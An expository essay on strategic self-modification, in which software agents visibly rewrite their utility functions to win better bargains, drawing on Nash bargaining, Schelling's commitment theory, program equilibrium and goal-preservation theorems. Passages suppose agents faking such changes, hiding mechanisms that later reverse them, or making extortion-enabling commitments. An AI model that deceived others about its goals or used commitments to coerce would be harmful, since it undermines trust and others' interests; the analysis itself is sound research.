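# Strategic self-modification in bargaining between agents that can verify each other's code

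## Bargaining, commitment and programs that read each other

Strategic self-modification means changing one's own preferences because others will see the change and act differently. A software agent may be able to do this more cleanly than people can, by rewriting the part of its code that determines what it wants and letting others read the code. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives a simple bargaining example. Two agents must split $100, and if they cannot agree, both get nothing. Without self-modification, an even split seems the natural outcome. If one agent rewrites itself before talks begin so that it would rather get nothing than accept less than $80, and shows the other its code, the other must choose between $20 and nothing. It will probably take the $20.

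Miller and colleagues describe an agent that gets enormous disutility from receiving less than 80 percent. If a failed negotiation brought the same disutility, the agent would still prefer $50 to nothing, and the other side could safely offer $50. For the self-modification to work, the agent must therefore prefer no deal to a deal below $80. If it then gets $80 instead of $50, it has gained $30 by its original preferences, which simply favoured more money. The strategy also depends on the other side not having made the same change. Miller and colleagues point out that two agents with this "eighty percent" utility function both leave with nothing.

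### Feasible deals and the Nash bargaining solution

The agent rewrote its utility function, which is a numerical description of its preferences over outcomes and over gambles between outcomes. Better outcomes get higher numbers, and a gamble's number is the probability-weighted average of the numbers for its possible results, so a coin toss between outcomes with utilities of 10 and 4 has a utility of 7. Nash (1950) notes in *The Bargaining Problem* that multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. An agent that only doubles all its utilities therefore still has the same preferences.

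With two bargainers, each possible deal yields a pair of utilities, one for each side. The feasible deals are all the pairs that some agreement could produce, including agreements to toss a coin between two deals. The disagreement point is the pair that results if talks fail. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) defines a bargaining problem by these two elements alone. If each agent's utility in the $100 case equals the number of dollars it receives, the feasible deals are all the ways of splitting $100 or less, and the disagreement point is zero for each.

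A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from no deal to a 50–50 split is a Pareto improvement, but moving from 50–50 to 80–20 is not, because one side loses. Once the parties have divided the full $100, however lopsidedly, no Pareto improvements remain, so avoiding waste doesn't determine how much each party gets.

A bargaining solution is a rule that does settle it, by picking one deal from the feasible outcomes, the disagreement point and the parties' utility functions. Nash's rule picks the deal that maximises

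(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the utilities that parties 1 and 2 get from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are the utilities they would get without one. Each bracket is therefore one party's gain from the deal, and the rule covers only deals that leave neither party worse off than having no deal. If party 1 receives x dollars of the $100, the product is x(100 − x), which peaks at 2,500 when x = 50. An 80–20 split gives 1,600.

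Nash proved that the product rule is the only one that meets four conditions a reasonable rule should meet. The parties should not settle on a deal when another would be better for both. If their situations are symmetric, they should gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen anyway should not change the outcome, and neither should rescaling either party's utilities. The product rule meets this last condition because tripling party 1's utilities triples every product, so the same deal still has the largest product. A rule that maximised the sum of the gains would not meet it.

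In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him for goods worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him for goods worth 9, a gain of 5. The product of their gains is 60. If Bill also gave Jack his box, which is worth 4 to Bill and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 8 and 6 and the product would fall to 48, so Nash's solution leaves the box with Bill.

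Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes, and took those tastes as given. The agent in the opening case exploits exactly this. After its rewrite, every share below $80 is worse for it than no deal. Among shares of $80 or more, x(100 − x) is largest at $80, so the rule that used to award it $50 now awards it $80. (This assumes that the agent still values dollars equally above $80, and dislikes smaller shares enough that no lottery over them is worth including.)

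### A game of two demands

Nash's rule describes the agreement rational bargainers should reach, but not how they reach it. In a small game that helps illustrate this, two parties simultaneously demand either High or Low, without seeing each other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row party's payoff.

| | Column demands Low | Column demands High |
|---|---|---|
| **Row demands Low** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
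| **Row demands High** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. In one equilibrium of this game, Row demands High and Column demands Low, and in another the demands are reversed. Both demanding Low is not an equilibrium, because either party could switch to High and get 60 instead of 50. Both demanding High is not one either, because either party could switch to Low and get 40 instead of 0. In a third equilibrium, both parties randomise, each demanding High one time in five. Each then averages 48, slightly less than the 50 they would get if both demanded Low, because one time in 25 they both demand High and get nothing.

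Each party would prefer to be the one demanding High, and the payoffs favour neither. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) call a situation a bargaining problem when the players prefer different efficient equilibria in this way. They study the risk of miscoordination, in which each player does its part in an efficient equilibrium, but not the same one. In the demand game, this happens when both parties demand High, and neither gets any money.

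### Gaining strength by giving up options

A party can get the better equilibrium by becoming visibly unable to accept the worse one. In the classic account, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that "weakness is often strength" in bargaining, because a party that cannot retreat leaves any retreating to the other side. He later called this "the idea of commitment" in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*.

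The essay's main example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The seller knows this, so they won't believe a buyer who simply announces a limit of $16,000. Schelling's answer is for the buyer to make the limit real by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then leave the buyer over $1,000 worse off than not buying. A seller who has seen the contract can take $16,000 or keep the house.

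Schelling also considers a buyer who likes the house because it is near their business. That buyer could move the business away, so that the house really is worth only $16,000 to them. This would also convince the seller, but it would be pointless, because the buyer would end up no better off than if they had paid the higher price. The bet works because it changes what the buyer will agree to without making the house less valuable to them. Similarly, an agent that rewrites its preferences aims to bargain as though a modest deal were worthless, while still getting something valuable by its original preferences.

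The bet works only if the seller can see it. Even then, the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it, which the third party should accept if the alternative is a sale at $16,000 and no forfeit. Part of the appeal of an agent changing its own preferences is that there is no third party to pay. The seller may also have made a commitment, perhaps to accept no less than $19,000, in which case there is no sale.

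*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe the actor will follow through, and calls the ability to make such commitments "dual-use". Such commitments can support treaties and contracts between parties that don't trust each other, but they can also enable extortion and brinkmanship.

The simplest thing an agent can commit to is an action. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of a player who sends a delegate with an irreversible instruction to play one strategy. In the demand game, if the delegate can only demand High, the other side must choose between 40 and 0, and it takes the 40.

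An agent can also bind itself to a conditional policy, which makes its action depend on what the other side has committed to. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a retailer who advertises a price of $500 and promises to match any competitor. But if two retailers each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by having each commitment respond to the other side's commitment (the text of the advertisement) rather than to the resulting price.

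An agent that changes its preferences, by contrast, can still demand either High or Low, and it picks whichever its new utility function favours. Suppose it comes to value yielding to a High demand at −10 instead of 40. Demanding High is now better for it whatever its opponent does. It gets 60 rather than 50 if the opponent demands Low, and 0 rather than −10 if the opponent demands High. An opponent that can see this will demand Low, and the agent gets 60.

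In a game this small, changing an agent's preferences has the same effect as sending the stubborn delegate. The two differ in situations nobody planned for, because a commitment to an action covers only that action, while new preferences affect every later decision the agent makes, including those unrelated to the negotiation that prompted the change.

### Programs as commitments

A conditional commitment needs something to carry it out and a way for the other side to inspect it, and computer code can provide both. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare with themselves.

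In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and outputs an action. If the programs are p₁ and p₂, player 1's action is p₁(p₂), the output of p₁ after reading p₂, and player 2's action is p₂(p₁). The players receive the payoffs for those two actions in the original game. Every program must eventually stop and output an action, whatever program it reads. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own program.

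For years, the study of programs that read each other was theoretical, and people wrote the programs by hand. Language models can now write and read such programs, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) finds that they develop strategies that analyse the opponent's code and adapt to it.

Tennenholtz's main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. In one version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, even though both would do better if both cooperated. In a one-shot game, which is played only once, players can't punish a defector in a later round.

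A player who irrevocably commits to cooperating in this game makes it safe for the other to defect and take 3. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) make the general point that no unconditional commitment leads to mutual cooperation here, but conditional commitments can make it stable.

Tennenholtz's conditional commitment is a one-line program: if the other program is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect. If both players submit it, each copy finds that the two texts match and cooperates, so each player gets 2. If player 2 instead submits a program with any other text, player 1's program detects the mismatch and defects. Player 2 then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both of which are worse than 2. The same is true for player 1, so neither gains by switching alone, and mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium.

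Defecting is tempting in the ordinary game because a player can switch from cooperating to defecting without changing the other player's action. That temptation disappears in the program game, where the switch changes what the other program does.

Tennenholtz was not the first to describe this program, which DiGiovanni and colleagues attribute to McAfee. The program also does not guarantee cooperation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz shows that program games can have many other equilibria.

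The program also checks the other program's text and not its behaviour, so two versions that differ by one space would defect against each other even though their designers had the same intention. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, cite earlier work in which LaVictoire and colleagues considered this test too fragile for practical use. If an agent's utility function is part of the code it submits, editing one line of that function is enough to fail the test and lose the other program's cooperation, whether the edit was meant to make the agent greedier or more generous.

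## When it pays an agent to change its own preferences

One would normally expect an agent that can edit its own goals to leave them alone. Suppose a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible considers switching to thumbtacks. It can only judge the two futures by the number of paperclips in each. A future self devoted to thumbtacks would make few paperclips, so the machine keeps its goal. The example comes from Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, the published version of their paper with the $100 split. Omohundro (2007) had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification.

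### A proof of goal preservation and its assumptions

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem. At each step, their agent chooses an ordinary action and the utility function that will guide its next choice. The environment responds with a percept, which is what the agent observes. The agent can edit its utility function in any way at any step.

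Whether an agent that can change its own goals will keep them depends on how it evaluates the future, and Everitt and colleagues compare three designs. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then, so its best plan is to install a function that gives everything the top score. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but predicts its later actions as if edits couldn't affect them, so it is indifferent to edits and may ruin itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that its edited self will pursue the edited goals.

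By the theorem, if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every policy it later switches to will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. It may still edit itself, perhaps to compute faster. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it permanently set its own utility to the maximum. A hedonistic agent would use the bug, but a realistic one wouldn't, because its future self would stop trying to win at chess.

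The proof assumes that an agent's percepts don't depend on its edits to itself. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption, and it is reasonable for a lone chess program. But in a negotiation, the agent's percepts include the other side's moves. When agents deliberately show each other their code, the other side can read an agent's new code and back down. The edit has then changed what the agent observes, so the assumption fails and the theorem no longer applies.

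Everitt and colleagues also point out that, in the standard model without self-modification, every policy is optimal for some utility function, namely the one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action matches the policy. An agent that can choose any utility function for itself can therefore commit to any course of action, much as Schelling's buyer did with a bet.

The theorem also requires the agent to be a perfect optimiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the assumption that edits have no direct effect on the environment, but allow the agent's choices to fall short of the best by up to ε in expected value. Because the agent discounts the future, a large loss later can count as only a small error today. If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the worst-case loss at step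 t grows as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most the agent could have gained. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that happens at step 67. Losses from mistaken beliefs or slightly wrong goals don't compound like this as long as the agent still optimises perfectly. An imperfect optimiser may therefore lose its goals gradually by mistake, rather than because changing them benefits it.

### The game-theoretic exception

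Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists three exceptions to goal preservation that arise because a utility function has a physical form. An agent might have preferences about its own utility function, such as wanting the stored function to equal zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. Omohundro considers both cases unlikely and finds the third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, more interesting. In a conflict, an agent might change its utility function to value revenge even when taking revenge harms the agent itself, then reveal the change to its opponent, giving the opponent a reason not to attack.

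This agent still judges the edit by its current goals, as in the goal-preservation argument. The only difference is that it also considers how others will respond to the edit.

Miller and colleagues argue that an agent's best behaviour, judged by its old utility function, can include the edit itself, so the agent can't always do as well by keeping that function and acting as if it had changed. They imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will shoot you unless your utility function really changes. Likewise, in the $100 case, an agent that only announces it will refuse $50 won't convince anyone who reads its code.

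### Scoring a change by the original preferences

Economists model an agent's changes to its own preferences in two stages. In the first stage, an agent with utility function u adopts a different one, u′, and the others observe this. In the second stage, everyone plays an equilibrium of the game in which the agent pursues u′. Economists then evaluate the outcome using the original function u.

Let b be what the others do if the agent keeps u, and b′ what they do if it adopts u′. Let a′ be the agent's own action after the change, and let V(b) be the most the agent could get, by u, when the others do b. Without the change, the agent chooses its best response and gets V(b). With it, the agent gets u(a′, b′). Its net gain is

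u(a′, b′) − V(b) = [V(b′) − V(b)] − [V(b′) − u(a′, b′)]

The left-hand bracket is the value to the agent of the shift in the others' behaviour. The right-hand bracket is what the agent loses through its own distorted choice. This loss is never negative, because V(b′) is the best the agent could have done. The agent gains from the change when the left-hand bracket is larger than the right-hand one. If nobody reacts, b′ equals b and the left-hand bracket is zero, so the agent can't gain, which is the goal-preservation argument again.

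A market with two firms shows both effects. Each firm chooses how much to produce, the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. Software agents that care only about profit run both firms. Agent 1 then rewrites itself to maximize its profit plus 3 for each unit it sells.

| | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
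| **Neither agent changes** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| **Agent 1 changes and agent 2 sees it** | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| **Agent 1 changes and agent 2 doesn't know** | 5.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 13.75 | 10 |

When agent 2 sees the change, it expects agent 1 to produce more and cuts its own output to 3. Against an output of 3, an agent that still cared only about profit would produce 4.5 and earn 20.25. Agent 2's cut therefore adds 4.25 to firm 1's profit (20.25 − 16), and agent 1's overproduction takes away 2.25 (20.25 − 18), for a net gain of 2. If agent 2 doesn't know about the change, firm 1 loses profit by overproducing and gains nothing in return.

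*Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2004) uses the same structure to explain biases in human negotiators. Each negotiator's preferences can drift within some range of the originals, and in equilibrium each has the distortion that best serves their original preferences, given everyone else's distortions. The surviving biases make negotiators tougher by making their threats to walk away more believable. This drift is unconscious and happens because some traders succeed and are imitated more than others, but a software agent could deliberately look for the best distortion.

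### Three conditions

Miller and colleagues list three conditions that they think cover most cases in which an agent would want to change its utility function. The agent must expect the change to leave it better off by its old utility function, it must care how others will interact with it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least partially. The first condition is decisive, and the other two describe when the agent's expectation is likely to be correct. An agent so powerful that nobody else's behaviour matters to it would have little reason to change.

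An agent can benefit from changing its preferences without becoming more aggressive. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, an agent promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has done so, giving her the reward would only leave the agent worse off. Alice foresees this and treats it badly. If the agent visibly rewrites itself to hate breaking such promises, Alice can trust it, and both may end up better off.

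An agent can also end up worse off by making itself unable to lie. Miller and colleagues describe an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroys it if it knows the castle is weak, and raids the surrounding fields if it can't tell. An agent known to be incapable of lying will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so if it stays silent, the attacker knows the castle is weak. If the agent loses 10 in a raid and 60 when its castle is destroyed, it loses 30 on average if it is known to be honest, but only 10 if everyone knows it might lie. If it loses just 15 when its castle is destroyed, it does better being honest, with an average loss of 7.5.

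The agent must also consider what further changes it might accept once its preferences are different. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each adopting a utility function that gives equal weight to both goals. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, under their new utility functions, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. Each change looked good to the agent making it, but the original paperclip maximiser now works against paperclips. It could have protected itself by including a rule in its first edit against any later change that its original preferences would reject. But an ally might trust it less if those preferences could still block future edits.

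An agent would often do best by its original preferences if it faked the change, or made a real one with a hidden mechanism that later reverses it. Other agents know this and will look for evidence that is hard to fake. The changed agent also has to check itself for a hidden mechanism, because it no longer wants its old goals back. Miller and colleagues count these precautions as a further drawback of changing.

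### Why a small distortion usually helps

The two-firm example is one case of a more general result. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) study families of distortions of a player's preferences. Each family is indexed by a number τ that is zero when the player cares only about its true payoff. In one family, a positive τ makes the player altruistic and a negative τ makes it spiteful. They prove that for almost every combination of a game and a family of distortions in a broad class, a player facing an undistorted opponent gets a higher true payoff with some nonzero τ than with τ = 0.

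The reason comes from calculus. Let π be the player's true payoff, x its own action and y the other player's. As τ moves away from zero, the player's true payoff changes at the rate

(∂π/∂x)(dx/dτ) + (∂π/∂y)(dy/dτ)

At an equilibrium without distortions, the player has already chosen the best x, so ∂π/∂x is zero and so is the left-hand term. A slight distortion of its own behaviour therefore barely reduces its payoff by itself. The right-hand term is the effect of the other player's reaction, and most of the proof shows that this term is almost never zero. When it isn't zero, a small τ with the same sign raises the player's payoff.

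In the two-firm market, if agent 1 adds τ to the value it places on each unit sold, agent 2 cuts its output, which raises firm 1's profit by 4τ/3 + τ²/36. The change also leads agent 1 to sell more than the profit-maximizing amount, which costs the firm τ²/4. When τ is 0.3, the firm gains about 0.40 and loses about 0.02. The net gain is largest at τ = 3, beyond which raising τ adds more to the loss than to the gain.

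The "almost every game" result from Heifetz and colleagues covers only games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions, payoffs are smooth, each player sees the other's preferences perfectly, and the equilibrium is not at the edge of the range. The demand game falls outside this class because it offers only two actions. If Row lowers its utility for yielding to a High demand from 40 to 35, it will still yield, and both of the equilibria in which one side yields remain. The change matters only if it pushes that utility below zero, as the earlier drop to −10 did. The theorem is also of little help with repeated games or games with private information. These often have many equilibria close together, so it isn't clear which one would follow a small change in preferences. Many real negotiations have these features. The theorem is strong evidence that distorting its preferences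 often helps an agent in strategic settings, but it doesn't show that a small distortion will help in any particular negotiation.

Distorted preferences may survive even without perfect observation. Heifetz and colleagues work through an example in which they survive when players observe each other's preferences with some noise. They also cite models in which preferences are completely hidden and caring only about true payoffs is stable.

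The theorem also concerns a player who changes alone. If both agents in the two-firm market choose the best distortion given the other's, each adds 2.4 to the value it places on each unit. Each firm then produces 4.8 and earns 11.52, compared with 16 if neither had changed, but neither agent would gain by undoing its change alone.

Mutual distortion can also leave both players better off. Heifetz and colleagues' example includes cases where one player's activity raises the return on the other's. Suppose each player's payoff is (12 + y/2 − x)x, where x is its own activity and y is the other's. Without distortions, each player gets 64. When both adopt their best distortion, each gets about 66.6, because each does more, which benefits the other.

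### Hiring someone with different preferences

People can't easily rewrite their own preferences, but they can appoint someone whose preferences differ from theirs. A firm's owners, for example, might base part of a manager's pay on sales. Heifetz and colleagues note that their theorem also applies to delegation, so in almost every game of the kind they study, a player gains by hiring a delegate with somewhat different preferences.

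In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) study games in which both sides can use delegates and the delegates' contracts are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. They show that any Pareto optimal outcome of the original game can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium outcome of the game with delegates. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the players' plans also form an equilibrium at every later stage, so nobody relies on a threat they wouldn't carry out. They illustrate the result with two competing firms.

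In the market above, the firms would jointly earn the most by producing 6 units in total, for a combined profit of 36. Split equally, that would give each firm 18, compared with the 11.52 each gets when both agents distort their preferences for their own advantage. So the ability to change preferences doesn't have to leave both firms worse off. But the theorem equally supports lopsided outcomes that are Pareto optimal. Delegation greatly widens the range of possible equilibria without determining which one the parties will reach, and customers would have little reason to welcome the one that is best for the firms.

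The result depends on both sides being able to see the contracts. However, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) find in *Unobserved Delegation* that hidden delegation can sometimes help, depending on the type of delegation, whether the game can repeat, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation. A firm's owners keep their own preferences when they hire a manager and might replace one who becomes too costly, but after an agent rewrites itself, there may be nobody left with its original preferences to reverse the change.

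### Would competition make agents alike?

Miller and colleagues suggest that fierce competition could push agents with very different goals towards nearly the same utility function. They assume that many agents with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive, that falling slightly behind is fatal, and that the agents don't coordinate to soften the competition. In their model, random pairs of agents play a game each day in which they can reliably cooperate only by signalling through their utility functions. Each agent gives a fraction p of its utility function's weight to influencing others and the rest to its other goals. If a higher p always brings more resources, agents with a lower p die out and p approaches 1.

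Most of this conclusion follows from the assumption that a higher p always helps. In the demand game, an agent that valued yielding at −1,000 instead of −10 would act the same way and get the same response, so beyond some point extra weight may gain the agent nothing. Extra weight could still help if others doubt the agent's resolve and prefer the partner with the strongest commitment, which is the kind of case Miller and colleagues have in mind.

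Even agents under strong pressure may not become alike. Miller and colleagues give the example of aggressive agents that do well against passive ones but badly against each other. In the demand game, if aggressive agents always demand High and passive ones always demand Low, both types do equally well when one agent in five is aggressive, the same proportion as in the equilibrium where both parties randomise. Above that proportion, passive agents do better, so competition preserves a mixture. Convergence could also undermine itself, because agents with shared values may find it easier to coordinate, and the argument assumes that they don't.

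In the January 2020 preprint, Miller and colleagues wrote that an agent in this environment "will abandon almost its entire original utility function". In the published paper, they made a weaker claim that fits their argument better, adding "under certain plausible conditions" and stressing that convergence to a single utility function is only a possibility.

Miller and colleagues also use strategic self-modification to challenge one version of the orthogonality thesis. The thesis, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated it, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. They reject the strong reading, on which this holds in any given environment, but not the weak reading, on which each combination need only be possible in some environment. A more intelligent agent will probably understand game theory better and change its utility function accordingly,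 so in an environment with powerful rivals, the goals it ends up with will depend partly on its intelligence.

This is a fair objection if an agent's final goal is whatever its utility function currently contains. But agents that make the same change to themselves can still have very different goals. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser might both rewrite themselves to refuse less than $80 of the $100, and still spend the money on different things. An agent that starts with a strange or dangerous goal will choose changes that serve that goal, and Miller and colleagues say that their analysis does not weaken the arguments about the risks of advanced AI.

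## Changing a utility function to win a larger share

The agent that refused any share below $80 changed which deals it would accept. An agent can also win a larger share by changing only its attitude to risk, while still preferring more money to less and any deal to none. Under Nash's rule, an agent that is less willing to risk losing the deal usually gets a smaller share, so it has a reason to rewrite itself to be more willing to take that risk.

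### How attitudes to risk affect the split

Suppose two agents divide one unit of money and get nothing if they disagree. Agent 1 values its share x at xᵃ, and agent 2 values the rest at (1 − x)ᵇ. An agent with an exponent of 1 has linear utility and is risk-neutral, so it values a gamble at its average payout. An agent with an exponent between 0 and 1 is risk-averse, because each extra bit of money adds less utility than the one before. With an exponent of 1/2, an agent's utility is the square root of its share. It values half the money at about 0.707, but a coin toss between everything and nothing at only 0.5, the same as a guaranteed quarter of the money.

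Nash's rule picks the x that maximises xᵃ(1 − x)ᵇ. The same x maximises the logarithm of this product, a ln x + b ln(1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives a/x = b/(1 − x), and therefore

x = a/(a + b)

Two agents with linear utility get half each. If agent 1 has square-root utility and agent 2 has linear utility, agent 1 gets 1/3. If agent 1 visibly switches to linear utility before bargaining begins, it gets 1/2. The switch raises agent 1's utility, measured by its original square-root function, from 0.577 to 0.707.

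Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, uses the same functions for a country negotiating to join the European Union. The country wants a high tariff on European imports and the Union wants a low one. If both are risk-neutral, they agree on half the maximum tariff, but if the country has square-root utility, the tariff falls to a third of the maximum. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule instead gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained, which sets the tariff at 0.38 of the maximum. The country would still benefit from becoming risk-neutral under this rule, though by less.

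Attitudes to risk affect the final split even though it involves no gamble. One explanation is that Nash's rule balances the two sides' willingness to risk a breakdown. Suppose each agent considers holding out for another hundredth of the money. At an even split, the linear agent would accept about a 2% chance of losing the deal to get it, but the square-root agent would accept only about 1%, so the linear agent can push harder. Once the square-root agent's share falls to a third, each would accept a risk of about 1.5%, and they can push equally hard.

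### Which risks matter

Economists often summarise this result by saying that less risk-averse bargainers are tougher. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, argue that this relationship is fragile, because toughness depends on an agent's aversion to breakdown and to deals nearly as bad. They show that an agent can be more averse than another to almost every gamble and still be the tougher bargainer.

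Suppose an agent gets 90% of its possible utility from the first tenth of the money and the other 10% from the rest, with utility rising at a steady rate within each range. It is risk-neutral when choosing between gambles on shares of a tenth or more, while an agent with square-root utility is risk-averse about all such gambles. But against an opponent with linear utility, the square-root agent gets a third of the money and this agent gets only a tenth, because it has much to lose if bargaining breaks down and little to gain from a share above a tenth. An agent that wants a larger share therefore only has to change how it compares deals with breakdown, and could remain cautious about everything else.

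Risk aversion can be an advantage when the deal is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, point out that a more risk-averse party may need better terms to compensate for the risk. Suppose party 1 has 4 units of money and considers a venture in which it is equally likely to win or lose 4. The venture also earns party 2 a guaranteed 4, some of which it can pay to party 1. If both are risk-neutral, Nash's rule sets the payment at 2. If party 1 instead values its total wealth by its square root, it needs a payment of at least 1 to accept, and Nash's rule raises the payment to about 2.39. An agent facing this kind of deal would gain by becoming more risk-averse.

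The effect also depends on how the parties negotiate. In *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* (Osborne, 1985), two people each demand more than half of a stream of output and produce nothing until one of them gives in. More risk-averse people give in earlier. However, if the two sides come from separate populations, a person can be worse off when potential opponents become more risk-averse, which is the opposite of what Nash's rule predicts. When people can also choose their opening demands, the less risk-averse may gain by pretending to be more risk-averse than they are. An agent would therefore need to know quite a lot about the coming negotiation to tell which way to change its utility function.

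### Why a taste for gambling can backfire

The formula a/(a + b) no longer applies if an agent goes beyond risk neutrality and adopts an exponent of 2 against a linear opponent. The formula would give the agent a 2/3 share, but the agent's utility function is now convex, meaning that each extra bit of money adds more utility than the one before. The agent would therefore prefer a gamble to a certain payment of the same average size, and Nash's feasible deals include lotteries.

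The convex agent values a guaranteed 2/3 of the money at only 4/9, and its opponent values the remaining third at 1/3. Both prefer a lottery that gives the convex agent everything with probability 5/9 and its opponent everything otherwise, which gives them utilities of 5/9 and 4/9. For every guaranteed split, some lottery of this kind is better for both agents. The product of utilities is largest among these lotteries when the odds are even, so Nash's rule selects a coin toss for all the money.

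The coin toss is worth 0.5 by the agent's original square-root utility. By the same measure, the agent would have got 0.577 from the certain third if it had never changed, and 0.707 from the certain half if it had stopped at linear utility. The new agent is content with the coin toss, but the change left it worse off by its original preferences.

### When both sides declare false preferences

Economists have mostly studied this kind of distortion as lying. In a "distortion game", each party declares a utility function, a bargaining rule picks a deal based on the declarations, and each party judges the deal by its true utility function. In the simplest version, everyone knows how each party ranks the risk-free deals, so the parties can only lie about their attitudes to risk.

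Suppose two parties bargain under Nash's rule and may declare only risk-averse or risk-neutral utility functions. Each does best to declare the least concave function that fits its known ranking of riskless deals, whatever the other side declares. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) found this for a single good, for which the least concave function is linear. *Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions* (Kannai, 1977) found it for several goods.

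Kıbrıs illustrates the result with the tariff negotiation. The table gives the tariff that follows from each pair of declarations.

| | Union declares linear utility | Union declares square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Country declares linear utility** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **Country declares square-root utility** | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The country wants a higher tariff and gets one in the top row, whatever the Union declares. The Union wants a lower tariff and gets one in the left column, whatever the country declares. Both therefore declare linear utility, and the tariff is 1/2.

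Mutual lying does little damage here. If both parties really have square-root utility, they end up with the same tariff as if both had been honest. If only one does, lying cancels that party's disadvantage. But in the two-firm market, mutual distortion left both firms worse off.

Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, questions why a party willing to lie would declare only risk-averse preferences. If parties can also claim to enjoy risk, they no longer have a single best lie. In this game, a coin toss decides who gets everything if the declared functions make the set of riskless deals non-convex, as in the failed change above. An efficient split can then be an equilibrium whenever both parties truly like it at least as much as the coin toss.

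When one agent has square-root utility and the other has linear utility, the square-root agent's share can be anything from 1/4 to 1/2. The upper end is the familiar result of both declaring linear utility. The lower end results when the square-root agent tells the truth and the linear agent declares that it values a share y at 1 − √(1 − y), a convex function. The two declared utilities then add up to 1 at every split, so Nash's rule gives each agent a declared utility of 1/2, which means a quarter of the money for the square-root agent and three-quarters for its opponent. A coin toss for everything would give the same declared utilities, but the linear agent can break the tie in favour of the certain split by declaring a slightly less convex function. If the square-root agent responds by declaring linear utility, it gets the coin toss, which it likes no better than a certain quarter.

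A taste for risk hurts a party facing a linear opponent but can help it against a risk-averse one. Gómez finds that a party that can credibly commit to its declaration before the other chooses can pick its preferred split from the range. When only risk-averse declarations are possible, going first brings no advantage, because each side's best declaration is the same whether or not it goes first.

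### Bargaining over several goods

With several goods, parties can also lie about which goods they prefer. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) shows that the outcome can still be sensible. For a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, the distortion game has an equilibrium that gives the parties the allocation they would reach if each started with half of every good and traded according to their true preferences, at prices that balance supply and demand.

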